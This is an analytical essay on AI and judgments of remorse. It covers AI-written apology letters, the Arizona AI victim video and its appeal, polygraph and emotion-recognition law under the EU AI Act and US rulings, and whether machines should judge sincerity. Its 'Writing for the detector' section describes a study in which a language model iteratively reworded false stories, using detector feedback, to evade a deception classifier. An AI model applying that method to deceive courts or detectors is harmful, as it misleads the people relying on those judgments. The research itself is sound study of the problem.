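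Molnar later wrote in The Conversation about two experiments with more than 1,300 people. Participants read messages that included an emailed apology, and those who knew it came from AI described the sender with words such as "lazy" and "insincere". People who often used AI were no more suspicious of unlabelled messages than people who never did.

These experiments measured reactions to a label, so they do not show that people who use AI are less sorry. They show that people are penalised if they admit using AI or get caught. Win was caught because a simple request to an AI program could produce nearly the same letters. A defendant who gave the program more detail, or edited its draft more carefully, would probably have escaped notice and might have received a larger sentence discount.

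Judges may be warier than the participants, particularly after a case that newspapers reported around the world. But a suspicious judge might penalise a defendant who simply writes well. Zhu and Molnar note that nobody can reliably determine how much AI contributed to a text, especially when a person and a program both worked on it.

### Writing for the detector

Software that scores sincerity would have the same difficulty, because a defendant could use a language model to improve the score. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on lies, which used a program that classified personal stories as true or invented with 78% accuracy. The researchers selected stories that the program had classified correctly and confidently, then asked people and a language model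 to reword each one to change the program's answer without changing the story's meaning.

Llama 3.3, a language model that was no longer among the strongest available, reworded the invented stories and got 90.6% of them past the detector, compared with 52.7% for people. It got 53.8% past on its first attempt. Both the model and the people could make up to ten attempts and saw the detector's score after each one, but a defendant might not be able to do this.

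Even innocent rewording changed the results. When the researchers asked the model only to paraphrase the invented stories, without mentioning lies, 35.4% of them passed as true. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating, retelling or summarising a false statement might have a similar effect. If a court used such a program to score a defendant's translated letter, the score would partly reflect the translation.

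The experiment tested one detector and used no apologies, so a remorse score would not necessarily produce the same percentages. But the incentive would be much stronger in court. Defendants would write for a score that could get them a shorter sentence, and those with the most to gain from AI would include people who could not write a convincing apology themselves.

This could make a flag from the detector evidence of sincerity rather than insincerity. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are insincere, and that they all use AI, which gets 27 of them past the detector. The 70 sincere defendants write their own letters, and the detector wrongly flags about a quarter of them, or 18. Of the 21 people flagged, 86% are sincere, compared with 70% of all defendants, so a flagged defendant is more likely than average to be sincere. The assumption that no sincere defendant uses AI is extreme, but the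 score would mislead the court in this way whenever sincere defendants were more likely than insincere ones to be flagged.

The developers could train the detector on AI-written apologies. It might then learn to flag AI's style, which would catch the Samoan speaker along with the man who typed one line. Defendants could also switch to a newer model to avoid detection. Keeping the scoring method secret would only slow down lawyers trying to work out what raises the score. A court could instead make defendants write their letters under supervision, without a phone, but that would again disadvantage people who write badly and would not stop anyone from memorising a draft.

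### The AI-generated victim in Arizona

AI can also affect a court's judgment of sincerity when everyone knows it is being used. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At the 2025 sentencing hearing, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey. His family then played a video in which Pelkey seemed to speak for himself. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*, the figure first said it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", then addressed Horcasitas and said it believed in forgiveness.

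Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words, and AI supplied only the face and voice. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had hoped the video would sway the judge. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved it. "I feel that that was genuine," he added, and he spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas.

Lang knew the video wasn't a recording. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". Yet he described the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. Sincerity requires a person whose feelings match the words, and Pelkey had been dead for more than three years. His family were angry and had asked for the maximum sentence, so it isn't clear that anyone in the courtroom felt the forgiveness that Lang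 found genuine.

Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike figure gave imagined statements undeserved authority. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they were consistent with something he had once written.

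On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court allowed the real footage of the victim, Pelkey, in the video but found the AI-generated part unreliable because it presented words his sister had imagined as coming directly from him. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges wrote that this part "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice, and that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

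The ruling on reliability was therefore about attribution, because the video showed Pelkey saying something he never said. A better likeness or a good guess about his views would not have satisfied the court. The court did not rule out every use of AI at sentencing, and its reasoning does not fully apply to Win's letters. She was alive, she had put her name to them, and Gilbert could ask her whether she meant them. The problem with her letters was that he could learn so little from them.

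Because Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the time, he had to show that it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. The court agreed, though it could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Forgiveness would normally favour a shorter sentence, and Lang remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. But he still imposed the maximum of ten and a half years, when prosecutors had asked for nine. Perhaps the video made him think more highly of Pelkey and so take the killing more seriously, or perhaps he would have given the same sentence without it.

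Lang will also conduct the new sentencing hearing, which had not been scheduled when Gault reported on the ruling in October. Wales says she is prepared to read out the same words herself.

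## What the law allows, and what is in use

In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona court had to decide whether a family could use AI to express a dead man's feelings. Using AI to judge a living defendant's feelings raises different legal questions. It is uncertain whether any court, parole board or probation service already does this. The model that rated remorse in Kentucky and Nevada parole hearings used recordings after the boards had decided, so it didn't affect anyone's release. But governments and companies have used lie detectors and similar tools on offenders, travellers, benefit claimants and job applicants, and some of the rules for those tools would also apply to a remorse score.

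### Lie detectors on probation

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and an examiner treats stronger reactions to certain questions as possible signs of lying. In England and Wales, the Offender Management Act 2007 allows ministers to make some sexual offenders take polygraph tests as a condition of release. Probation services have used the tests nationally since 2014, and Parliament extended the power to some terrorist offenders in 2021.

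Examiners mostly ask about conduct, such as whether an offender has contacted children. Parliament evidently thought the tests useful enough for managing offenders but not for convicting them. Prosecutors cannot use an offender's answers or physical reactions against him in a criminal trial, but probation staff can use them to supervise him more closely, and what he admits can lead to his return to prison.

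Much of the usefulness of polygraph tests comes from what people admit. A man who expects the test to catch him may disclose that he has bought a second phone, and the police can then look for it. This can work even if the polygraph is inaccurate, as long as he believes in it. A remorse detector might frighten someone into admitting that he isn't sorry, but nobody could check that admission the way the police can look for a phone.

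### Voices, faces and the border

Some American police forces have used software that is supposed to detect lies from stress in the voice. In a study funded by the US Department of Justice, researchers led by Kelly Damphousse asked 319 people recently arrested in Oklahoma about their drug use, then compared their answers with urine tests. Two voice programs caught only about 15% of those who lied about recent drug use. But fewer people lied than in an earlier survey of arrestees that did not use voice analysis, so the programs may have deterred lies they could not detect.

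Britain's Department for Work and Pensions funded trials of similar software on benefit claimants' phone calls from 2007, but gave up on it in 2010 after inconsistent results. The American company HireVue sold software that scored job applicants' video interviews. In 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, which it said added little to an analysis of their words. In the European Union, the same change can also move a product into a different legal category.

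The best-known European experiment was iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU funding. Before their journey, travellers would sit in front of a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would analyse small movements of their faces for signs of deception and send human guards a risk score.

In an early laboratory test on 32 people, the deception detector was correct about 75% of the time. If it were 75% accurate for both liars and honest people at a real border, and 1% of travellers were lying, about 97% of its warnings would be wrong.

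The project's partners ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but the system never became part of routine border checks. In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to obtain documents about the system's ethics and legality. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the release of some of them, and in 2023 the Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal for more. Both rulings were about access to documents, so neither court decided whether an automated lie detector at the border would be lawful.

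### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by their intended use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk. Developers may sell high-risk systems that meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A remorse detector could be banned, high-risk or neither, depending on who uses it and what it analyses.

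The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Such data come from a person's body or way of behaving, and include facial images, voice, posture and typing rhythm. The Act's examples of emotions include shame and embarrassment but not remorse. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give "emotions or intentions" a broad meaning. Remorse would almost certainly count. The resolve to change that turns remorse into contrition would arguably count too, since it is an intention. A developer could not avoid the definition by claiming to detect a remorseful "attitude" instead.

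The Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on what the software infers and from which data, not on how accurate it is. Detecting an obvious expression is not enough. A program that counted how often a defendant cried would fall within the definition only if it also concluded from his tears that he was sorry. Software that detects pain in a face falls outside the definition, because the Act treats pain as a physical state. Software that detects remorse is therefore treated more strictly than software that detects pain, although it is less reliable.

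Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the ban to a call centre that uses voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not to one that tracks its customers' anger. The ban also covers job applicants and students seeking admission.

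An employer therefore may not scan an employee's face for remorse at a disciplinary meeting, and a university may not scan the face of a student accused of plagiarism. The ban does not stop a criminal court from scanning a defendant's face. This difference is hard to justify, because the ban rests on doubts about the science and on the unequal power between employers and workers or between schools and students. The science is no better in a courtroom, and the European Commission itself describes a "significant degree of power imbalance" in law enforcement. Defendants usually have a lawyer, a public hearing and a right of appeal, which an employee at a disciplinary meeting may not. But those protections would help little if neither the lawyer nor the appeal court could show that the software was wrong.

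A court that used such a system would be using high-risk AI. Outside the banned settings, all emotion recognition is high-risk, and so are polygraphs "and similar tools" when law enforcement authorities use them. The European Commission lists voice stress analysis, eye-tracking and AI that interprets microexpressions, body language or "speech cues" among these tools. For the purposes of the Act, it counts criminal courts, prisons, and probation and parole services as law enforcement authorities. Software that analysed a defendant's behaviour during an apology to detect lying could count as both emotion recognition and a tool similar to a polygraph.

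A developer cannot avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final decision to a judge, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. But the Act's requirements may protect defendants less than they seem to. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, and developers must declare their systems' accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum score. For a system that assesses remorse, the declared figure would probably measure its agreement with observers, and a judge could mistake that for how often it is right about whether defendants are remorseful.

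### Software that reads only the words

Written words are not biometric data. The European Commission says, for example, that the ban does not cover AI that infers emotions from a text to define an article's tone. A program that reads only a defendant's apology letter would therefore not be an emotion recognition system, even if its developer claimed it could detect remorse. It would be one if it also analysed the rhythm of the defendant's typing. A developer could apparently avoid the definition by transcribing what a defendant says in court and scoring only the transcript.

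One reason to treat words differently is that people choose what to write in a letter, whereas a camera can capture expressions they did not intend to show and may not know about. But the distinction does not reflect a large difference in accuracy. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, programs were only slightly more accurate when they used speakers' words rather than their voices to predict how pleasant or unpleasant the speakers said they felt. A defendant could also be harmed as much by being wrongly labelled remorseless from his letter as from his face.

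Other parts of the Act could still apply to a text-only program. The most likely is the high-risk class for AI that helps judges research and interpret facts or the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. In the European Commission's draft, this class covers help with all or part of a case. A judge deciding whether remorse should reduce a sentence has to make a finding about the defendant and then apply the law to it. Software that assessed the sincerity of the defendant's letter for the judge would help with that finding.

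Under the draft, software that checks a judge's draft decision for missed factual questions can be exempt from the high-risk duties, provided it does not "assess credibility" or suggest answers. Software that only searches the evidence and shows the judge where something appears is not high-risk either. A model that found a defendant's message mocking the victim and left the judge to interpret it would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also labelled his apology insincere on the basis of that message.

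A probation officer might instead use the letter to predict reoffending. The Act classes AI that assesses this risk for law enforcement authorities as high-risk, whether it analyses faces or text. This would include a "remorse score" trained on reconvictions. The Act also bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the European Commission says the parole tool in its example is not banned, because a conviction already links the prisoner to a crime.

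Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution is also high-risk. The draft's examples include judging a witness's credibility by checking whether statements agree with one another and with verified facts, which software can do from a transcript. This category could cover a program that assesses an apology before sentencing. It would be harder to apply to a parole hearing years later, when the prosecution is over.

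Software can also be high-risk because it profiles people for law enforcement, even if it doesn't analyse anyone's face or voice. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of the Commission's draft examples, gives the example of software that flags possible extremists using sentiment analysis of online posts, posting patterns and networks. This class, too, is limited to detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

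The table shows how the Act would probably treat six imaginary uses.

| Use | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| An employer scans an employee's face for remorse | Banned |
| A criminal court scans a defendant's face for remorse | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| A judge receives a sincerity score for a letter | High-risk, as help with interpreting facts |
| A probation officer uses the letter to predict reoffending | High-risk, as risk assessment |
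| A parole board that is not a court scores the letter's sincerity alone | Unclear |
| A defence lawyer scores a client's draft letter | Not high-risk |

Parole boards are the hardest case to classify. In Germany and France, judges decide on early release, so the rules on software that helps judges would apply. But under the draft, those rules do not cover non-judicial bodies that make similar decisions. If such a board used software to score sincerity because it thought remorse deserved credit, rather than to predict reoffending, the software might not fall into any class, though it could still count as a tool "similar" to a polygraph because it would be looking for deception. However, the European Commission describes those tools mainly in terms of bodily signals, and it is unclear whether "speech cues" include the words themselves.

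The defence lawyer's software falls outside the high-risk category because the lawyer is not acting for a court or a law enforcement authority. The defence could therefore use software to make a letter seem more sincere without meeting the high-risk duties that a court would have to meet before using the same software to look for insincere letters.

The Commission published the draft for public comment in May 2026, so these answers could change. The final version is due by the end of the year, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. Even then, only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

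### When the EU rules take effect

The high-risk duties for all these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were not ready.

The delay can last longer for systems already in use. High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installed a remorse detector in autumn 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the high-risk duties applied. Data protection law and national rules on fair trials would apply throughout.

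The delay did not affect the ban in workplaces and schools. The law firm VdA notes that the transparency duties for organisations using emotion recognition also kept their original date of 2 August 2026. These organisations must tell people when they are exposed to it, unless it is lawfully used to detect, prevent or investigate crime. Sentencing is arguably none of those, so a court that scanned a defendant's face today would probably have to tell him. A program that read his letter is not an emotion recognition system, so the duty would not cover it and he might never learn that there was a score to challenge.

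### Lie-detector evidence in American courts

In the leading American case on lie detector evidence, Edward Scheffer, an airman working as an informant in military drug investigations, denied during a polygraph test that he had used drugs since joining the Air Force. The examiner saw no sign of deception, but a urine test showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken it. He wanted to support his testimony with the polygraph result, but a military rule prevented him from doing so.

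In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that experts disagreed about whether polygraphs were reliable. Some studies found them 87% accurate, while others found them little better than a coin toss. All eight justices in the majority accepted that this disagreement justified excluding the evidence.

Thomas also argued that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job, quoting an earlier ruling that "the jury is the lie detector". Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues did not, and they doubted whether banning all polygraph evidence was wise. They also saw some tension between the ban and the government's extensive use of polygraphs.

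Better evidence could overcome the objection that a remorse detector is unreliable, but no degree of accuracy would overcome the objection that a person should decide whether to believe a defendant. Only four of the nine justices endorsed anything like the second objection, and they were concerned with juries, whereas a judge decides the sentence in most American cases.

*Scheffer* would also give a defendant little direct protection against a remorse score. The Court allowed the military to exclude polygraph evidence but did not require every court to do so, and New Mexico's courts admit it under certain conditions. The case also concerned a trial. Most of the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply at sentencing, where judges can consider a wider range of information if it seems reliable enough. A defendant could still challenge a remorse score as unreliable, but a rule against lie detectors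 at trial might not keep the score out at sentencing.

American employment law is closer to the EU's ban. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, including voice stress analysis, but exempts government employers. Like the EU, Congress gave workers a protection that it did not give defendants. The Act depends on the kind of inference as well as the setting. It covers devices used to give an opinion about whether someone is honest, without requiring proof that a particular device is inaccurate.

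### Guidance for judges who use AI

Some common-law courts have issued guidance that applies more directly to judges' use of chatbots. In November 2024 the Supreme Court of New South Wales told its judges not to use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) to assess or analyse evidence before giving their reasons. Asking a chatbot whether a letter of apology was sincere would seem to break that rule. The rule restricts the task, so it applies however accurate the model is.

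Under a practice note that took effect in February 2025, the court also bars people who appear before it from using generative AI to produce affidavits, witness statements, character references or other material that they submit as evidence. On its face, the ban would cover a defendant's letter of apology, so Michae Win's letters might have broken a rule in that court. In Christchurch, however, Judge Gilbert told her that AI was a good tool.

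Judges in England and Wales have more discretion. Their guidance, first issued in December 2023 and revised in 2025, accepts that AI may help with tasks such as summarising long documents, but recommends against using it for legal analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for what they publish in their names. The guidance also warns them not to enter private information into public chatbots, which would rule out entering most letters from defendants. These warnings are mostly about reliability and confidentiality, so they would apply less to an accurate program on the court's own secure system.

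Neither set of guidance applied to Gilbert, who sits in New Zealand, and his experiment would have raised few of these concerns anyway. He gave the AI tools no private information, and he compared the results with Win's letters himself.

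## Whether a machine should ever be asked

Some critics object to asking a machine to judge remorse at all, and a more accurate one would not satisfy them. If the only problem is that the software makes too many mistakes, courts and legislators can wait for better software and change their rules as it improves.

### The case for asking

The strongest argument for asking does not require the machine to be especially good:

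- Judges, jurors and parole boards will judge remorse whether or not they have software.
- They judge it inconsistently and with bias.
- A machine can treat everyone alike, and researchers can test and correct it.
- It should therefore at least assist them.

People will probably judge remorse anyway. Even Bandes, who has spent years criticising how courts do it, told WPR that it would be hard to exclude remorse entirely, because people connect it with empathy and the ability to learn from mistakes. Some proposals for automated sentencing overlook this. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) assumes that the relevant facts are settled before sentencing, so credibility no longer matters. But in New South Wales a judge can disbelieve an offender's unchallenged evidence of remorse at sentencing.

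Institutions can still change how much remorse counts. Bronnimann describes a study of parole hearings held between 2007 and 2010 for Californian prisoners serving life sentences. Expressing remorse had no significant effect on release, but psychological assessments did. Prisoners whom psychologists rated as low-risk on every measure were more than twice as likely to get parole as those with at least one higher rating. Remorse may still have influenced the boards, because the researchers worked from transcripts, which don't show a prisoner's manner, and some of the assessments included remorse as an item.

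There is good evidence that people judge remorse inconsistently, and research on parole adds to it. In a 1986 study by Ruback and Hopper, parole commissioners predicted how prisoners would do after release, first from the file and then after an interview. Their second predictions were less accurate. A 2009 Canadian study found that highly psychopathic offenders were 2.5 times as likely as other offenders to get conditional release, even though the boards had their psychopathy scores. Bronnimann suggests that the prisoners' words and manner may have fooled the boards in both studies. Smith argues that impressionistic judgments of remorse also favour articulate, well-educated defendants with good lawyers.

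However, the 1986 study also suggests that if interviews make predictions worse, boards could give them less weight, which would be cheaper than using software. A program that analysed the interviews might detect something useful that the commissioners had missed, but its developers would have to show that it did.

### From consistency to accuracy

A program with fixed settings will give the same letter the same score every time, which no judge can guarantee. Consistency can improve accuracy as well as fairness. Psychologists have found that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments can predict outcomes better than the expert, because it leaves out variation caused by tiredness or mood. If judges were usually right about remorse but made random mistakes, a program trained on their decisions might outperform them for the same reason.

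But if judges share a mistaken idea of what remorse looks like, the program will learn it and apply it without exception. Suppose a prisoner's medication leaves his face blank, and half of all parole panels would take this for coldness. If he appears before three panels that judge independently, the chance that all three will misread him is one in eight. A program that had learned to treat blank faces as cold would misread him every time, yet it would be just as consistent as one that had learned to ignore them and never made that mistake.

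Researchers can test a program in ways they can't test a judge. They can submit the same letter under different names, or play the same words in a different accent, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the program is responding to something irrelevant, and the developers can try to fix it. But a program that gave everybody five out of ten would pass all these tests, so passing them does not show that a program can recognise remorse.

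Defenders can reply that judges have never passed such a test either. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare AI in sentencing with what courts do now, not with an ideal that no court meets. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* answers that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what we are trying to achieve. Chiao's comparison is possible for predictions of reoffending, because researchers can check the judge and the program against the same reconvictions. For remorse, they have no right answers to check either one against. The program could be better or worse than the judge, so defenders can't assume that it is better.

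### Whether advice stays advice

A judge can ignore a machine's advice, but that doesn't guarantee the advice is harmless. The best evidence on how people use such advice comes from experiments with automated lie detectors. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 Americans each read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether it was a lie. They knew that half the statements were lies. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and if they accused the writer of lying, the writer could lose a bonus.

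The researchers had trained an algorithm that correctly classified 67% of statements, including 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths. Some participants had no access to it, some automatically saw its prediction, and others could pay 5p to see it. The table shows the results, with the shares of liars and truthful writers calculated from the published accusation rates.

| Access to the algorithm | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused | Correct judgments |
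|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Prediction shown to everyone | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Prediction available for 5p | 33% | 31% | 51% |

When everyone saw the prediction, participants caught more than twice as many liars with hardly any increase in false accusations, which is a good result for advisory use. When participants had to ask for the prediction, they accused more truthful writers as well as more liars.

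Only 31% of participants who had the choice paid for the prediction, but those who did relied on it heavily. When the prediction was "lie", 85% of them accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who were shown the same prediction without asking for it. People who paid accused 58% of writers, while people who chose not to pay accused 20%. Those who paid don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with, because in another version of the experiment, where the researchers let people ask for the prediction but then withheld it, the people who asked accused only 28% of writers.

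von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation. The people who asked also tended to think it was better than they were. Judging a stranger's weekend plans for 50p is very different from deciding whether to release a prisoner, so nobody should expect a parole board to produce the same percentages. But an official who decides to consult a program about one suspicious apology is more like the people who paid than like those who saw a prediction automatically.

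People can also ignore good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged statements about events such as operations and car accidents with help from a fictitious AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and made its answers match the stated accuracy. On a 100-point scale, participants moved its "deceptive" verdicts an average of 19 points towards truthful, but its "truthful" verdicts only five points towards deceptive.

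Participants who used the accurate AI ranked statements less well (AUC 0.76) than the AI would have alone (0.90). Those who used the inaccurate AI did about as well as that AI. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it. Letting a person have the final say can therefore remove the benefit of a good program.

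They also report that people departed further from the AI's verdict when it was more confident. This may be partly a result of how departure was measured, since someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider in the middle would be five points away from a hesitant verdict and 45 away from a confident one. The reluctance to accuse is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that only 40% of participants followed an accusation they had not asked for. This reluctance might not protect defendants, because many judges already suspect "crocodile tears", and a judge who expects insincerity may be willing to accept a program's accusation.

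The timing of advice matters too. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025), people watched contestants on a British game show promise to share a prize, then estimated the chance that each would try to take it all. An algorithm flagged some contestants as very likely or very unlikely to do so, and its flags were right 75% of the time.

People who saw the flag before the video gave an average estimate of 65% for contestants flagged as likely to steal and 27% for those flagged as unlikely. People who saw it afterwards gave 53% and 36%, and people who saw no flags gave the same two groups 44% and 37%. Only flags shown before the video significantly improved accuracy. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see a flag before the video look for evidence to support the flag.

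A parole board would therefore face a problem whether it saw a remorse score before or after the hearing. If members saw the score first, they might interpret everything the prisoner did in light of it. Seeing it afterwards, they might take little notice of it, and a board that learned to disregard the score would have little reason to buy the program. Still, the later score seems safer when the program's accuracy is unknown. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which tested people matching faces with an AI's help, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance.

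Telling people how accurate a program is can help them decide how far to trust it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants made a choice and could then switch to an AI adviser's answer. With an adviser that was right only 20% of the time, they did worse than they had on their own, unless the researchers told them how poor it was. With a 60% accurate adviser, they improved whether or not they knew its accuracy.

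A court could not use this remedy for remorse, because the developers could disclose only how often their program agreed with observers.

### Asking a chatbot whether someone means it

An official can now ask a machine to judge sincerity without a court or employer buying special software. Suppose an employee emails his manager to apologise for shouting at a colleague. She pastes the email into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether he means it. The chatbot might answer that he seems sincere because he names the colleague and makes no excuses. That describes the email fairly, but he may have asked the same chatbot to write it.

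The manager has chosen to ask, so she may be inclined to follow the answer. She may also overestimate how well the machine can judge sincerity. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that participants relied on poor advisers because they overestimated how good AI was at detecting lies. People who see a chatbot solve hard mathematics or programming problems have some reason to expect it to be good at other things. As models improve at tasks with checkable answers, managers may trust them more about sincerity, even if the models get no better at judging it.

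Informal use also leaves the employee with little protection. If the manager never mentions the chatbot, the employee can't find out what she asked, and a slightly different question might have produced a different answer. The EU's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work does not help him, because it does not cover inferences based only on text. A probation officer who asked a chatbot about an offender's letter could cause more harm, especially if the answer went into a pre-sentence report as the officer's own impression.

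Developers could train chatbots to respond differently to such questions. A useful answer would explain that the wording can't settle whether the employee is sincere, then point out what he admits, what he leaves out and which of his claims the manager could check. It could also suggest that she talk to him. The same kind of answer could help someone wondering about a friend's apology, but misjudging a friend is less serious than a mistake by someone who can dismiss an employee or recommend prison.

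### A machine that is never wrong

We can imagine a machine that everyone knows is always right about whether people are remorseful, how strongly and about what. Nothing like it exists, but imagining it lets us separate objections to a machine's mistakes from objections to asking a machine to judge remorse at all.

A machine that judged remorse would have to identify what people believe and why they feel as they do. As Pugh and Maslen point out, remorse requires beliefs, feelings and intentions that are related in the right way.

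A defendant whom a program scores three out of ten for remorse currently has no fair way to dispute the score, because no independent fact could show that he deserved an eight. He can't disprove a judge's impression either, as defenders of software can point out, but a judge has to give reasons, and an appeal court can reject them. A different judge might also see him differently, whereas every court in the country could be using the same program.

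Secrecy makes this problem worse, but publishing the program's method would not solve it. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The Prindle Institute's *Automation in the Courtroom* explains that the courts let the company keep its method secret. If the company had published it, experts could have compared the program's predictions with later convictions. An expert with complete access to a remorse program would have no equivalent record to check its judgments against. This objection would not apply to the perfect machine, because it would make no mistakes, though a defendant could still argue that his remorse should not affect his sentence.

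A man in prison for a murder he did not commit has no remorse for it, and an accurate machine would detect none. If the parole board rewards remorse, he will serve longer than a guilty man who is sorry. At present he must choose between telling the truth and feigning remorse in the hope of going home. The machine would detect the pretence, so greater accuracy could make his position worse.

One reply is that parole boards can stop requiring people to admit guilt. California's regulations already forbid its board to require an admission, according to Bronnimann, and some states have released prisoners who maintain their innocence. This helps, but an innocent prisoner would still be at a disadvantage if the board counted remorse in favour of release.

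A better reply is that a machine able to detect remorse must also be able to detect whether he believes he committed the murder. If it reported that he honestly believes he did not, that would be a good reason to reopen his case. However, the court would have to ask it that question, and honest belief does not prove innocence. Pugh and Maslen cite a review suggesting that 25–40% of people found guilty of homicide claim not to remember it. Some are probably pretending, but others may sincerely doubt that they are to blame.

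Some prisoners admit the act but deny that it was wrong. Bronnimann describes a father who killed his severely disabled daughter shortly before she was due to have another painful operation. He maintained that the killing was morally justified, and he got parole only after an appeal overturned the parole board's refusal. Even if a machine confirmed that he felt no remorse, the board would still have to decide whether he should spend longer in prison for disagreeing with the law.

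The objection from mental privacy becomes stronger as the machine becomes more accurate. A perfect machine would reveal what a prisoner thinks and feels even if he had decided to keep it to himself, whereas random guesses would reveal nothing about his mind, though they could still lead to unjust treatment. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict how people act on their beliefs in some circumstances, but not what they think. Keeping someone in prison longer because of what a machine detected about his feelings comes close to punishing him for his thoughts.

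Courts already investigate what defendants were thinking, for instance when they decide whether a killer intended to kill. But intention helps determine which crime a defendant committed, and courts infer it from evidence of what he did and said. The machine would be used to assess his attitude now, perhaps years later, and would not require him to do or say anything.

Another reply is that only volunteers need take the test. Offenders already choose whether to claim that they are sorry, and anyone who wants credit for remorse might reasonably have to prove it. But volunteering would be a free choice only if the parole board could not find out who had refused, because refusing would otherwise become evidence. If 60 of 100 prisoners are remorseful and nearly all of them volunteer, the board will conclude that almost everyone who refuses is unremorseful. A remorseful prisoner who objects to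 having a machine examine his mind would then lose either his parole or his privacy.

A program that analyses only a defendant's letter of apology intrudes less than one that searches his phone calls and old messages for signs of remorse, because he chose the words in the letter. The search would intrude even if the program was often wrong about what it found. The privacy objection therefore applies to present software to some extent, depending on what the software reads.

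People usually express remorse to someone who can accept it, refuse it or ask for more. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the words of an apology but are probably not the kind of agents that can apologise. It seems doubtful that software can accept an apology either, since nobody has wronged it and it can't forgive on the victim's behalf.

Defenders of machine assessment can argue that the machine doesn't need to be the one receiving the apology. An interpreter can tell a victim what the offender said without being the person he is apologising to, and a machine's assessment could likewise go to a judge or victim, who then decides how to respond. If the only purpose is to predict reoffending, this arrangement seems to lack nothing important.

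But a hearing can do more than produce a report. *Revisiting Justice* (Dagan, 2025) studies parole hearings in Israeli homicide cases, which involve prisoners, victims' relatives, lawyers for the state and board members, and proposes understanding parole in moral terms. Bronnimann describes a Californian parole hearing in which a man convicted of rape said he wished he could hug his victim and make her feel better. The commissioners were disturbed that he did not realise she would hate this. A commissioner could tell him so and see whether he understood, while a low score from a machine would leave him to guess what he had said wrong.

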